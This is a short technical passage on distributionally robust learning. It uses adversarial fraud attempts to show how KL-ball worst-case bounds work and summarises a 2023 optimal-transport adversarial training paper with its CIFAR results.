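The ball's worst case is most realistic when an opponent is looking for the model's mistakes. Suppose a filter misses 1% of fraud attempts. Fraudsters learn which attempts succeed and copy them until they make up 20% of all attempts. The KL divergence of this shift is 0.43, and the worst-case miss rate over a ball of that radius is also 20%, so the bound is exact here. An uncertainty set that lets only the proportions of known fraud types change could miss this shift, because the successful attempts may be a small part of every type.

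Fraudsters can also invent attempts unlike any in the training data, which a KL or chi-square ball does not cover. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences (2023)* therefore lets the adversary move data points as well as reweight them. Adding this to existing adversarial training methods, which train a model on deliberately altered inputs, improved performance against a strong set of image attacks by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.
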